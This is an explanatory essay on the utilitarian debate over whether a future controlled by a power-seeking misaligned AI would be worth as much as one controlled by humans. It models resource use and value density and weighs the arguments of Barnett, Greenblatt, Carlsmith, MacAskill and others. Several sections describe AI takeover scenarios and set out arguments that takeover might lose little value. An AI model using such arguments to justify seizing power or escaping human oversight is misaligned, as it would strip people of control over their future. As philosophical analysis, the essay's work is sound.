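# Would a Future Controlled by a Misaligned AI Be Worth as Much as One Controlled by Humans? The Utilitarian Debate

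## The question and the comparison it makes

In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the plainest example. Writers on the subject usually also include AI takeover, in which one or more misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals differ from what their builders intended) gain lasting control of most resources against human wishes. Either event would end human control of the future, and for many purposes it makes sense to discuss them together, but they differ in what happens afterwards.

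If an asteroid killed everyone, the stars and galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could have reached would go unused, assuming no other civilisation reached them. If an AI took over instead, it would probably use them. More matter and energy would help it with almost any goal, and an AI capable enough to defeat humanity could probably develop the technology to reach other galaxies. The question is how much a future in which an AI uses these resources for purposes no human chose is worth compared with one in which people stayed in charge.

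### Why the argument about asteroids does not carry over

The utilitarian case for putting existential risk first goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom argued that, with very advanced technology, the accessible region of the universe could sustain a very large population of people living happy lives, so every year of delay in colonising it means losing an enormous amount of good. He nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the welfare in it, should maximise safety rather than speed, meaning the probability that colonisation eventually occurs rather than how soon it does.

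Under that definition, an AI that kills everyone and then settles the galaxies has not prevented colonisation, because it has colonised them itself. Bostrom wanted colonisation for the sake of the happy lives, and an AI's colonies may contain none. But that depends on what the AI would build, so the claim needs an argument. The asteroid case needs no such argument, because an asteroid would leave nobody to be happy.

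Later discussion often treats human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as one case. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, authors now typically use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than the loss from delay. Carl Shulman, for instance, reasonably applied it to a sudden asteroid impact that wipes out humanity. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, describes a prevailing approach to the long-term future as trying to avoid "roughly zero-value futures", namely human extinction and misaligned AI takeover. Extinction directly implies a value of roughly zero, but assigning that value to takeover depends on conclusions about the AI's values and about the minds, if any, that it would create.

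Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case for concern into six premises. The fifth is that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He grants that anyone optimistic about the future such systems would create should think the loss smaller, but he spends little time on the point. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's potential, doesn't settle whether the sixth premise is true. As Carlsmith notes, Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. If the AI that takes over is a moral agent, one could describe its takeover as destroying humanity's potential or, with some strain, as one way of using it. Which description fits depends on how good the resulting future is, which is the question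 at issue.

Let *H* be the expected value of the future under human control and *A* its expected value after an AI takeover, with an empty universe as the zero point, and assume that *H* is positive. Let *r* be the ratio *A*/*H*. An AI takeover then lowers the expected value of the future by *H* − *A*, which equals (1 − *r*)*H*. If *r* is 0, takeover is as bad as the asteroid. If *r* is one half, it is half as bad. If *r* is 1, takeover loses nothing on this measure, and if *r* is greater than 1, it is a gain. The ratio can also be negative, because an AI might fill the universe with more suffering than happiness, in which case the asteroid would have been better. Most of the disagreement in this debate is about the size of *r*.

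The ratio concerns how much would be lost if an AI took over, which is a separate question from how likely a takeover is. In April 2021 Carlsmith roughly estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate above 10%. Those figures include his confidence in the sixth premise, so they are not estimates of the chance of takeover alone.

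### Who is in charge on each side

Human control means that people, or successors they deliberately choose, decide how to use the resources. It does not require that biological humans still run things, or even that many of them still exist. If people think the matter over for a thousand years and then hand most of the galaxies to AIs whose values they have examined and approved, that counts as human control, because the handover was their decision. Matthew Barnett's essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) questions whether human control is worth more to a utilitarian. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that people who keep control can always create AIs with the preferences they want later on. He added that if he shared Barnett's factual views, he would be keen on a political campaign for humanity to hand most resources to an AI successor whose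 moral views people could agree were reasonable without knowing what position they themselves would end up in. If such a campaign succeeded, the result would count as human control.

Carlsmith takes a similar view. He thinks that sharing power with AI agents may turn out to be right, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power. But he wants any decision to share it to be deliberate and informed.

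The definition also covers human rule of any quality. It includes both a single dictator with a billion obedient machines and a world parliament. If one of them would use the galaxies far better than the other, *H* is an average over very different futures.

A future counts as AI-controlled whether one AI or many hold power. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Humanity could be in the same position if many AIs of similar strength competed and bargained among themselves. A takeover also doesn't have to cause extinction. An AI could kill people to remove them as obstacles, but Carlsmith notes that it could also gain much of its power peacefully, for example by selling valuable goods and services, and might leave the losers alive with a small share of the resources. The comparison covers only futures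 controlled by either AIs or humans, so it leaves out mixed cases in which humans fail to dislodge a misaligned AI and settle for dividing power with it. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last, since the AI would still have reasons to want more.

The question concerns a particular kind of AI, and people in this debate have sometimes talked past each other because they had different kinds in mind. Barnett uses "unaligned AI" for any AI that does not share the preferences of its creator or user. He compares it to an employee, who doesn't share all the employer's aims and largely for that reason needs a wage. Most employees still do their work and fit into the surrounding culture. An AI like that may be misaligned only in the mild sense that most humans' preferences differ from those of most other humans, and it may never try to seize anything.

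The comparison concerns an AI that tried to seize power and succeeded. It therefore had goals that more power would serve, and it pursued them against the wishes of the people alive at the time. How much this lowers the expected value of what it does next is disputable, and some motives for seizing power are worse than others. Still, evidence about typical AI systems, such as the politeness of a commercial chatbot, is relevant to the comparison only if there is reason to think that an AI that seized power would resemble them.

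### What a total utilitarian counts

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it and whenever they live. Creating a happy life adds to the sum just as improving an existing one does, so an empty universe is a large loss on this view. If a million equally happy beings of another kind exist instead of a million happy humans, the sum is the same, so the view gives no inherent reason to fill the universe with humans in particular.

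Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Hedonistic utilitarians think it consists of pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience, so an hour of enjoying music adds to the total whether the listener's mind runs on neurons or chips. Preference utilitarians think it consists of getting what one wants, so a novelist who wants her book to outlive her is better off if it does, even though she won't be alive to experience it.

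Hedonistic and preference utilitarians can disagree about the value of an AI that wants paperclips and makes a galaxy's worth of them. To the hedonist, the galaxy is worth no more than bare rock unless something felt good along the way. The preference utilitarian has to decide whether the AI's preferences count. Barnett holds that whether the AI is conscious should matter much less on this version, in which case the paperclips could be valuable because the AI got what it wanted. A preference utilitarian who thinks that only conscious beings have preferences worth counting would agree with the hedonist about a galaxy where nothing was conscious.

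The comparison also relies on scope sensitivity. Values are scope-sensitive if twice as much of a good thing is about twice as good, even at astronomical scale, so two galaxies full of happy lives are worth about twice as much as one. Many ordinary values are not scope-sensitive. Someone who wants a comfortable house and healthy children can have nearly everything she wants with far less than a galaxy, and a second galaxy would add almost nothing for her. On a scope-sensitive view, nearly all of the future's value depends on what happens beyond Earth.

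Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a scope-sensitive view, but people can hold such a view without being strict utilitarians. In his exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt said only that long reflection might plausibly lead him to something close to utilitarianism. Much of the argument still holds for people like him, provided they think that more of a good thing is always better.

### Whether an AI matters, and whether it should rule

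An AI that can be happy or suffer is a subject of welfare, meaning its own life can go well or badly. It does not follow that it would be fine for this AI to run the universe, though the inference is easy to make. Whether it would be fine depends on what the AI does, as a decision-maker, with the resources it controls.

An AI's moral status doesn't determine how valuable the future it creates would be. Suppose an AI feels deep satisfaction whenever it completes another factory, and it covers the galaxies with factories in which nothing feels anything. Its satisfaction counts, and mistreating it would have been wrong, but the future it makes may be worth very little because it contains only one contented mind. Now suppose an AI feels nothing and aims to create as many flourishing minds as it can. No one could wrong or benefit it, but a hedonistic utilitarian should be delighted to see it in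 charge.

The two questions overlap in one kind of case, where the ruling AI spends its resources on running copies of itself and the copies are conscious. The welfare of the AI and its copies would then be most of what the future contains. How likely this is depends on what such an AI would want, which we cannot infer from its capacity for happiness.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss a related pair of dangers: creating unaligned AI systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration in their own right. They argue that if people do create systems that merit such consideration, avoiding both dangers would be extremely hard. Their argument requires that the same system can pose a threat and deserve decent treatment. Carlsmith likewise says that some beings whose welfare counts will try to seize power and will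 be willing to harm humans to get it. Deserving decent treatment does not entitle an AI to the accessible universe, just as it does not entitle a human to it.

### What the comparison leaves out

A total utilitarian counts the deaths of people now alive in the same sum as everything else, and if the future could be as large as Bostrom supposes, eight billion deaths are a tiny part of that sum. But most people think that killing someone wrongs her, and that the wrong does not shrink because many happy beings will exist later. They also think that people have a right to a say in their own future, which an AI could violate without hurting anybody. And many are attached to the human species itself and would mourn its end even if they were sure that its replacement was happier.

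The comparison is compatible with all of this, since it holds these considerations fixed to isolate one other. Barnett judges AI alignment, which he understands as getting AIs to share human preferences, from three moral perspectives. Under total utilitarianism, he finds its value unclear and perhaps close to neutral. Under the other two, one that gives weight to preserving the human species and one that chiefly values people who are alive now or will be soon, he calls alignment clearly valuable in almost any scenario, because humans badly want not to die and AIs that shared their preferences would try to protect them. So a reader could accept that *r* is exactly 1 and still regard an AI takeover as one of the worst things that could happen.

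People who work on existential risk often appeal to the astronomical number of future lives at stake, but that appeal supports work against AI takeover only to the extent that *r* falls short of 1. If *r* were 1, the case for preventing takeover would have to rest on the people now alive, their rights and the species they belong to. Most readers will find that case sufficient, but it may lead to a different conclusion about how much to spend on AI rather than on asteroids or pandemics.

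### How the debate developed

In 2003 Bostrom equated safety with the probability of eventual colonisation, without asking who the colonists would be. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, separated an AI's welfare from the worth of its goals and asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. Barnett argued in 2024, partly in answer to Bostrom, that utilitarians have no strong reason to prefer human control. Greenblatt and others replied that he had overlooked value that people would create on purpose. The research organisation Forethought published a series of papers by MacAskill, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, which its publication list dates to 3 August 2025 (*William MacAskill*). They asked how far a future without a catastrophe could still fall short of what is possible.

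## How value is counted when the resources are galactic

Estimating *r* requires knowing how much of the universe each controller would reach, what it would do there, and how much welfare would result. People who disagree about *r* often disagree about only one of these, so it helps to consider them separately.

### How much there is to use

The estimates in *Astronomical Waste* cover only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star, built with advanced molecular nanotechnology, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. One star could then power about 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the supercluster about 10³⁸. Bostrom also estimates that the supercluster could support 10²³ biological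 humans, if an average star can support 10 billion. He assumes in both cases that the lives would be worth living.

Bostrom limited his estimate to the supercluster because it was big enough to make his point. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how much further a civilisation could spread. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, by showing that travel between galaxies is easy for anyone who can travel between stars. In their scheme, machines take the planet Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn the material into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers launchers that fire self-copying probes at every reachable galaxy, with spares in case some hit dust. The probes can reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%.

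The six hours in the title of "Eternity in Six Hours" are how long the Sun would have to power the most energy-intensive version of the launch if each probe's replicator, the part that copies itself, weighs 30 grams. That weight is a guess, based partly on the fact that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. But the exact weight matters little, because even with a 500-ton replicator the launches would take between roughly 750 and 11,400 years, which is very short on a cosmic timescale.

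*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates the physical limit on how far we could reach, without proposing how to get there. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside that distance the affectable universe. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe, but that is still about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2003) had earlier estimated that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is within Ord's range.

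Ord's limit of 20 billion galaxies is nearly five times the number that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes reach at 99% of light speed. Almost all of the gap arises because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and because their probes coast after launch, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. Ord calculates his limit for light, which does not slow down. He adds that travellers could maintain a constant speed by stopping along the way to accelerate again. The distance they could reach would then be proportional to their speed, and the amount of matter to the cube of their speed. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at nearly light speed.

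How much of this matter anyone could use is much less certain. According to Ord, about 98% of it is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and we don't know how to use either. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light, so a civilisation that could use black holes this way would have far more energy. Waiting might help even more, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilisation that waited 500 billion years could in principle get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy. He treats the figure as an upper bound, since hardware may not work reliably in such cold.

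These limits also assume the standard cosmological model, in which a constant dark energy accelerates the expansion of the universe. Somewhat different kinds of dark energy would give similar results, but if the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, the whole analysis would have to be redone.

### Shares and densities

Most of this uncertainty drops out when one future is compared with another. The value of a future can be written as

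*V* = *R* × (*s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃ + …)

Here *R* is the amount of resources that the controller uses. Each *s* is the share of them that goes to one use, and the shares add up to 1. Each *d* is the value density of that use, or the welfare it produces per unit of resources. A density can be zero, as with a warehouse full of machines that feel nothing, or negative, if the use causes more suffering than happiness. Bostrom's two figures for the Virgo Supercluster have the same *R*. If the simulated and biological lives are equally good, the densities differ by a factor of 10¹⁵.

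If humans and an AI would expand equally far, *R* is the same in *H* and *A* and cancels out of the ratio. Someone could therefore hold a firm view about *r* without knowing whether 10²¹ or 10²³ stars are within reach. *R* still matters for other comparisons, such as how much weight a total utilitarian should give to the distant future relative to people alive now.

The two controllers face the same physics and would probably end up with similar technology, so equal expansion is a reasonable starting assumption. It could still be wrong, because they might want different things. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that on some environmentalist views the best outcome would keep most of the accessible cosmos as a nature preserve. If humans adopted such a view, their *R* would be tiny. An AI that only wanted to secure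 one building on Earth might also leave most galaxies alone, though it might want them as a defence. Even a difference in speed could matter. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a controller that launched at 99% of light speed would reach more than five times as many galaxies as one that launched at 80%. (What other civilisations would do with galaxies that nobody from Earth claimed is a further complication.)

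*H* and *A* are also expected values, so a few very good possibilities can account for nearly all of either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humans will use everything at density 1, and a 90% chance that they will use everything at density 1/1,000. The expected density is then about 0.1, and 99% of it comes from the first possibility. We could correctly describe the most likely human future and still know almost nothing about *H*. Similarly, a small chance that an AI would want to fill the universe with happy minds might contribute more to *A* than everything else AIs are likely to do.

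### Deliberate and incidental value

Value is deliberate when someone set out to produce it. For example, a foundation might fill a star system with happy minds because it wants them to exist. Incidental value is a by-product. If a mining company runs its equipment with AIs that happen to enjoy digging, their enjoyment is incidental, since the company would have used AIs that felt nothing if they had been cheaper.

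Deliberate value doesn't require a moral motive. An agent that spends a star's energy on its own bliss is also producing welfare on purpose. Barnett made a related point in his exchange with Greenblatt, arguing that a utilitarian has no reason to discount happiness just because its motive was selfish. Greenblatt answered that agents who care only about their own pleasure have no reason to create anyone else, so they may turn vast resources into the welfare of very few beings.

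The distinction matters because the two kinds of value could differ greatly in how much is produced per unit of resources. Someone who wants to produce welfare can design minds solely for that purpose, while a mining company will design minds that dig well and will spend much of its energy moving rock. But far more resources might go to mining and similar activities than to creating happy minds.

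Suppose 1% of all resources go to creating value deliberately, at density 1, and the other 99% go to uses that produce welfare only incidentally. The table shows how the total value depends on the density of those other uses.

| Density of the other uses | Value from the 1% | Value from the 99% | Deliberate share of all value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00099 | about 91% |
| 1/99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
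| 1/10 | 0.01 | 0.099 | about 9% |

If other uses of resources produce 1/1,000 as much value per unit as deliberate uses, the 1% devoted to deliberate value produces almost all of the total, but if they produce 1/10 as much, it produces only a small share. The two contributions are equal at 1/99, because the other uses receive 99 times as many resources. If people devoted 10% of resources to deliberate value, the contributions would be equal at 1/9.

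These numbers make a large difference to *r*. Suppose the table describes human control, and an AI would produce the same incidental value per unit of resources as humans but no deliberate value. If the incidental density is 1/1,000, *A* is worth about 9% of *H*, so an AI takeover loses most of the value. If it is 1/10, *A* is worth about 92% of *H*, so the takeover loses little. Two people could therefore agree about what humans and AIs would want but disagree about how much a takeover would lose, because they disagree about how much welfare there is in ordinary economic activity.

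Greenblatt expects nearly all the value of either future to be deliberate. But nobody has measured the densities, and for a hedonist they depend on whether working AIs would be conscious at all. Some might even be negative. If 1% of resources produced deliberate value at a density of 1, and the other 99% had a density of −1/10 because the AIs doing the work suffered, the total would be about −0.09. Much of the case for human control depends on a separate dispute about who would produce deliberate value, and how much.

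### How far value density can vary

The table gives deliberate value a density of 1, which assumes that everyone who tries to create good experiences would create equally good ones. Greenblatt doubts this. He guessed that two agents who were both maximising good experiences, as each understood them, might each judge that the other produced far less value per unit of computation, "easily 100x lower, maybe more". One agent might fill its galaxies with quiet contentment and the other with intense bursts of triumph, and each would think the other was wasting nearly all of its resources.

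If an AI devotes 1% of its resources to good experiences as it understands them, and these have a density of 1/100 by human standards, they add only 0.0001 to the total. With an incidental density of 1/1,000, *r* rises from about 9% to about 10%. So if Greenblatt is right, an AI that cares about good experiences is hardly better, from a human point of view, than one that doesn't, unless it devotes a much larger share of its resources to them. The AI could make the same argument about humans. The guess also isn't specific to AIs, so two humans could differ 100-fold unless something brings their values together.

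Greenblatt did not derive the number, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reasons to expect differences of this size. They think value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are enormously better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow the same pattern. Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss that accompanied his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have made the trade.

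This is weak evidence for a factor of 100. The respondents rated memories on a scale each had to invent, many reported a ratio much closer to 2, and wealth and citations are not measures of welfare. But all of these people had ordinary human brains. A civilisation that could design minds from scratch could choose from many more possibilities, so the range would probably be wider than any survey of humans could find.

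Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that uncertainty is enough to produce a fat tail. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the best experiences are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, and a 90% chance that they are no better. Their expected value is then about 100 times that of ordinary experiences. But this calculation uses ordinary experience as the fixed unit. If you use the best experience instead, the same beliefs imply that an ordinary experience is worth about 0.9 of it on average. Our familiarity with ordinary experience is some reason to use it as the unit, but uncertainty alone should not persuade anyone who prefers the other unit.

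### What counts as welfare

Densities also depend on what welfare is. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the main theories of welfare give similar advice today, because money, health and education tend to make people happier and also help them get what they want. The theories would give different advice to a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. A hedonistic utilitarian might assign close to the highest possible density to a galaxy full of machines that feel constant bliss but know nothing, have no friends and never make a choice. The same galaxy might be worth almost nothing on an objective-list theory, which holds that things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. A galaxy of artists and scientists who struggle, achieve things and love each other might have a low density on the hedonistic view and a high one on the objective-list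 view.

If a preference utilitarian counts the satisfaction of an AI that wanted paperclips, how much it adds on a total view depends on how many beings have their preferences satisfied and how strong those preferences are. A single AI with a galaxy of paperclips is only one satisfied being. Doubling the number of paperclips doubles the welfare only if a preference for twice as many paperclips counts for twice as much. To produce a lot of value per unit of resources on this view, a controller would have to create huge numbers of beings with strong preferences that take few resources to satisfy. An AI might happen to do that, for example by running many copies of itself, but it would not need to do so to satisfy its own preferences.

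Preference utilitarianism raises the incidental density if it counts the preferences of beings that aren't conscious. A mining AI that wants to dig and does so then adds to the total even if it feels nothing. How far this moves *r* towards 1 depends, as in the table, on how much preference satisfaction the workers produce compared with what someone could produce by aiming for it directly.

### Why the scale needs a zero and a top

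A ratio like *r* makes sense only if everyone agrees on what counts as zero, which for *r* is an empty universe. Twenty degrees Celsius, for example, is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water.

Moorhouse and MacAskill fix two points on their scale, giving extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. They value any other future by comparing it with a gamble between these two. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The comparison concerns only how good the options are, so a person could accept it and still think it wrong to take the gamble on everyone's behalf. They count an outcome as extinction only if no morally valuable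 successor replaces humanity, so an AI takeover that killed everyone would not automatically have a value of 0.

If value is proportional to resources, a flourishing civilisation that filled the Milky Way and went no further would be worth about one 20-billionth of the best possible future, which rounds to zero. Yet the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and with Bostrom's figure of 10 billion biological humans around each, it would have room for 2.5 × 10²¹ people at a time. A future can therefore round to zero on this scale and still be one that anyone alive today would find astonishingly good. A future worth a tenth of the best would be 2 billion times as valuable as the Milky Way civilisation, so saying that a future reaches a tenth is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

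We also can't tell how a future compares with human control just by knowing that it rounds to zero beside the best. Suppose the best future is worth 1, human control is worth 0.1, and an AI's future is worth 0.01. The AI's future is worth 1% of the best, which many people would call roughly nothing, but *r* is 10%. If human control and the AI's future are instead each worth a millionth of the best, both round to zero and *r* is 1. People who think that near-best futures are rare are claiming something about how far *H* is from the best. They can't conclude anything about *r* until they also say how far *A* is from the best.

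### When more resources do not mean proportionally more value

The calculations so far have assumed a scope-sensitive view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views linear, and note that many people find their consequences fanatical. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed future in which 100 billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives in our solar system.

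One way to avoid this is to hold that additional resources add less and less value. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of well-used galaxies, a future with 20 million of them is worth about 71% as much as one with 20 billion, although it contains only a thousandth as much welfare. An AI takeover that is a nearly total loss on the linear view would be a moderate loss on this one. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside because they still let value grow without limit, which implies that some fanatical gambles are worth taking, and because they give up the principle that each region contributes to the total independently of the others. Bostrom notes that diminishing returns might apply to only part of the good, such as variety but not happiness. At galactic scale, the part that keeps growing in proportion to resources would then dominate, and the view would behave almost like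 a linear one.

Others prefer a bounded view, on which total value can never exceed some limit. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, the view is linear for practical purposes, because the universe is much bigger than the part we could affect. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, cites a finding that the universe is at least 7.7 times the size of its observable part, with 99% confidence. Since we can affect less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, our share of the whole is below 1%, and any smooth curve looks almost straight over such a short stretch. This argument assumes that the rest of the universe already contains a great deal of value. If life existed only on Earth, its descendants would produce all the value in the universe, and the curve would bend within the range they could reach.

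The limit could instead apply to the difference that a civilisation from Earth makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. A low enough limit would change *r* completely. Suppose that one galaxy of flourishing nearly reaches it. Humans who devoted 1% of 20 billion galaxies to flourishing would produce 200 million times that amount. An AI whose activities had a welfare density of one millionth would produce 20,000 galaxies' worth as a by-product. Both futures would be very close to the limit, so *r* would be about 1. If the AI's future contained no welfare, *r* would be 0. The difference between a density of one millionth and a density of zero therefore matters enormously on this view, though it hardly matters on a linear one.

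Bounded views of this kind have serious problems. They can favour an option that is less likely to reach some levels of total value in the universe and no more likely to reach any other. They also need a rule for combining good and bad. One rule subtracts total suffering from total happiness and then applies the limit to the result. Under this rule, if happiness and suffering are almost exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, adding a single happy solar system could change the future from as bad as extinction to close to the best possible.

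The other rule applies the limit to happiness and suffering separately and adds the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this more natural, especially if there is no limit on how bad suffering can make things. But if one star system of flourishing is enough to get halfway to the limit on happiness, then one star system of misery can cancel it, even if all the other 10²² stars are doing well. Under this rule, once both controllers had produced plenty of happiness, the comparison would depend almost entirely on which allowed less suffering.

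## The case that the two futures are roughly comparable

If humans and an AI would reach the same resources with the same technology, *r* differs from 1 only if they would use those resources differently. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (8 April 2024), Barnett argues that total utilitarians have been too quick to assume that humans would use the resources better. He suspects many of them picture a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, and he thinks the AIs people are likely to build would be nothing like that.

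### Whose preferences win

Barnett starts from the impartiality of utilitarianism, which gives preferences no extra weight for being human. AIs will want what people want if engineers succeed in aligning them, and something else if not. In either case the AIs will probably get what they want, so a utilitarian who knows only this much has no reason to prefer that alignment succeed.

The two outcomes could still differ in value, but the difference would have to come from something other than whose preferences prevail. Barnett considers two possible sources. AIs that share human preferences might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create other conscious beings. He thinks anyone who believes either claim has to argue for it, and he finds the arguments weak.

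The usual reason for expecting little from a misaligned AI is that its goals would be arbitrary. Barnett replies that plenty of human goals are arbitrary too. A luxury wristwatch has no moral importance, yet getting one may please the man who wants it, and a utilitarian counts his pleasure. An AI that wants a paperclip could be in the same position. Christiano had written that people who expect to be happy for their AI descendants are thinking of children, and that it would be just as accurate to think of corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its profit. Barnett's answer is that PepsiCo's machines could still be conscious and enjoy succeeding. (He expects consciousness to arise readily in sophisticated minds, which many people dispute.)

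The watch example shows that satisfying a worthless goal can produce real value. The amount could be small, though, because neither the man nor the AI has a reason to create more minds like their own unless those minds would help achieve the goal.

Barnett also doubts that an AI's goals would be as strange as making paperclips. Developers train AIs largely on human-produced data whether or not alignment succeeds, so a misaligned AI would learn many of the same concepts of value as an aligned one. He expects its preferences to resemble those implicit in the data, but not match them exactly. He concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, as a historian can understand chivalry without endorsing it. How often that happens depends on how training works, so appealing to impartiality can't settle it.

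### How utilitarian humans are

Barnett argues that few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, which he notes is becoming less common, most people express no strong preference for adding conscious beings to the universe. He thinks their most common motive for creating such beings is to use them for another purpose, such as producing meat.

Some common intuitions conflict with utilitarian aims. Most people would rather keep wild habitats natural than intervene to help the animals. If AIs cared less about nature, they could cover protected land with data centres that supported immense numbers of conscious AIs, while AIs that respected human wishes would leave the land alone. People are also reluctant to use coercion to raise birth rates. Barnett knows of no country that has suggested forcing people to have children, or letting parents sell their children's labour to make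 large families profitable, though he thinks strict total utilitarianism would plausibly recommend such policies.

He infers that humans set a low standard, which AIs might well match or exceed. In the discussion after the essay, he compared creating happy minds to building pyramids. Humans aren't very interested in pyramids, so one could easily expect another intelligent species to build as many, or more.

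Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that it matters why any humans are utilitarians. He thinks it is largely because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. An AI without empathy might have no interest in creating happy minds, which would be less than humans have even if their interest is weak. Such an AI might also lack anti-utilitarian impulses, such as the human attachment to wilderness, but that wouldn't give it utilitarian ones.

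Barnett answered that AIs probably would feel pleasure and pain, and that they would at least be able to model what others feel, because this is useful. He doubted that they would also need to share others' emotions, because utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, whom psychologists often describe as sharing emotions less. Shah thought this extrapolated much too far from the evidence. He seems right, since comparing people with more and less empathy provides little evidence about minds that may have none.

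### What rich people would buy

Some humans are utilitarians, though, and under human control they would presumably own some of the galaxies. Barnett explained in an earlier essay why he expects this to matter little. He predicts that if people solve alignment, they will use their AIs mainly to raise the consumption of whoever is alive then. He reasons that, to a first approximation, aligned AI would make existing people much richer, so he looks at how people spend money now. In 2019 the median American household devoted 3.1% of its spending to charity and voluntary gifts, and most of the rest went on things like housing and vehicles. Barnett observes that people today are many times richer than people were a few centuries ago, and that this hasn't made them selfless. He expects people to settle the universe for the return on their investment.

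If he is right, most resources would go to consumption whoever was in control. Both humans and a misaligned AI would use conscious AIs as workers if those were cheaper or better at the job than unconscious ones. The incidental value density would then be about the same in both futures, and it might be negative in both. Barnett considers it at least somewhat likely that the capacity to suffer would make AIs more productive or easier to train, in which case people might tolerate the suffering of their AIs as they now tolerate that of farm animals.

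Household budgets are weak evidence of how people would spend a galaxy's resources, because someone who had bought every house and holiday she could use would still have nearly all of her galaxy left. One commenter suggested that selfish desires would by then be easy to satisfy, and that moral values would direct most of the remaining resources. Barnett replied that it is very unclear whether anyone can satisfy selfish desires this way, since people today aren't obviously more altruistic than their much poorer ancestors.

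But his own figure is a problem for the argument. If people devoted 3.1% of resources to creating welfare at a density of 1, and everything else had a density of 1/1,000, that 3.1% would produce about 97% of all the value. Very little of today's giving aims at anything like this, but even a tenth as much, 0.31%, would produce about three quarters of the value. For consumption to bring *r* close to 1, either AIs must devote a similar share to creating welfare, or consumption itself must produce a lot of welfare per unit of resources.

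Barnett told Greenblatt that he hadn't meant to place most of the value in the minds of workers. He thinks people consume things partly to be happy, and that a rich enough consumer, human or AI, could give itself extremely intense happiness.

### Many AIs or a few rich humans

Greenblatt's point that selfish agents have no reason to create anyone else also counts against rich humans. He thought ten billion of them would be a radically inefficient way to turn the accessible universe into welfare. Barnett took this as a further argument for AIs, saying that if alignment makes a small human population enormously rich, the result is plausibly worse than a far larger population of unaligned AIs who each consume less.

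A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each consumer's welfare is the natural logarithm of their consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount, and one unit of consumption is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad. Suppose also that there are 10²⁰ units to share. Ten billion humans would get ten billion units each and have a welfare of about 23 each, or 2.3 × 10¹¹ in total. If 10¹⁸ AIs shared the same resources, each would get 100 units and have a welfare of about 4.6, but their total would be 4.6 × 10¹⁸, 20 million times the human total. In this model, total welfare is highest when the population is so large that each member consumes about 2.7 units.

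The result depends on diminishing returns within each mind. If a human could enlarge her own mind and get twice the welfare from twice the resources, the number of consumers would not matter. The model also counts only the owners' welfare. Ten billion very rich humans would have enormous numbers of AIs working for them, and if AIs can be happy when they are in charge, they might also be happy as employees.

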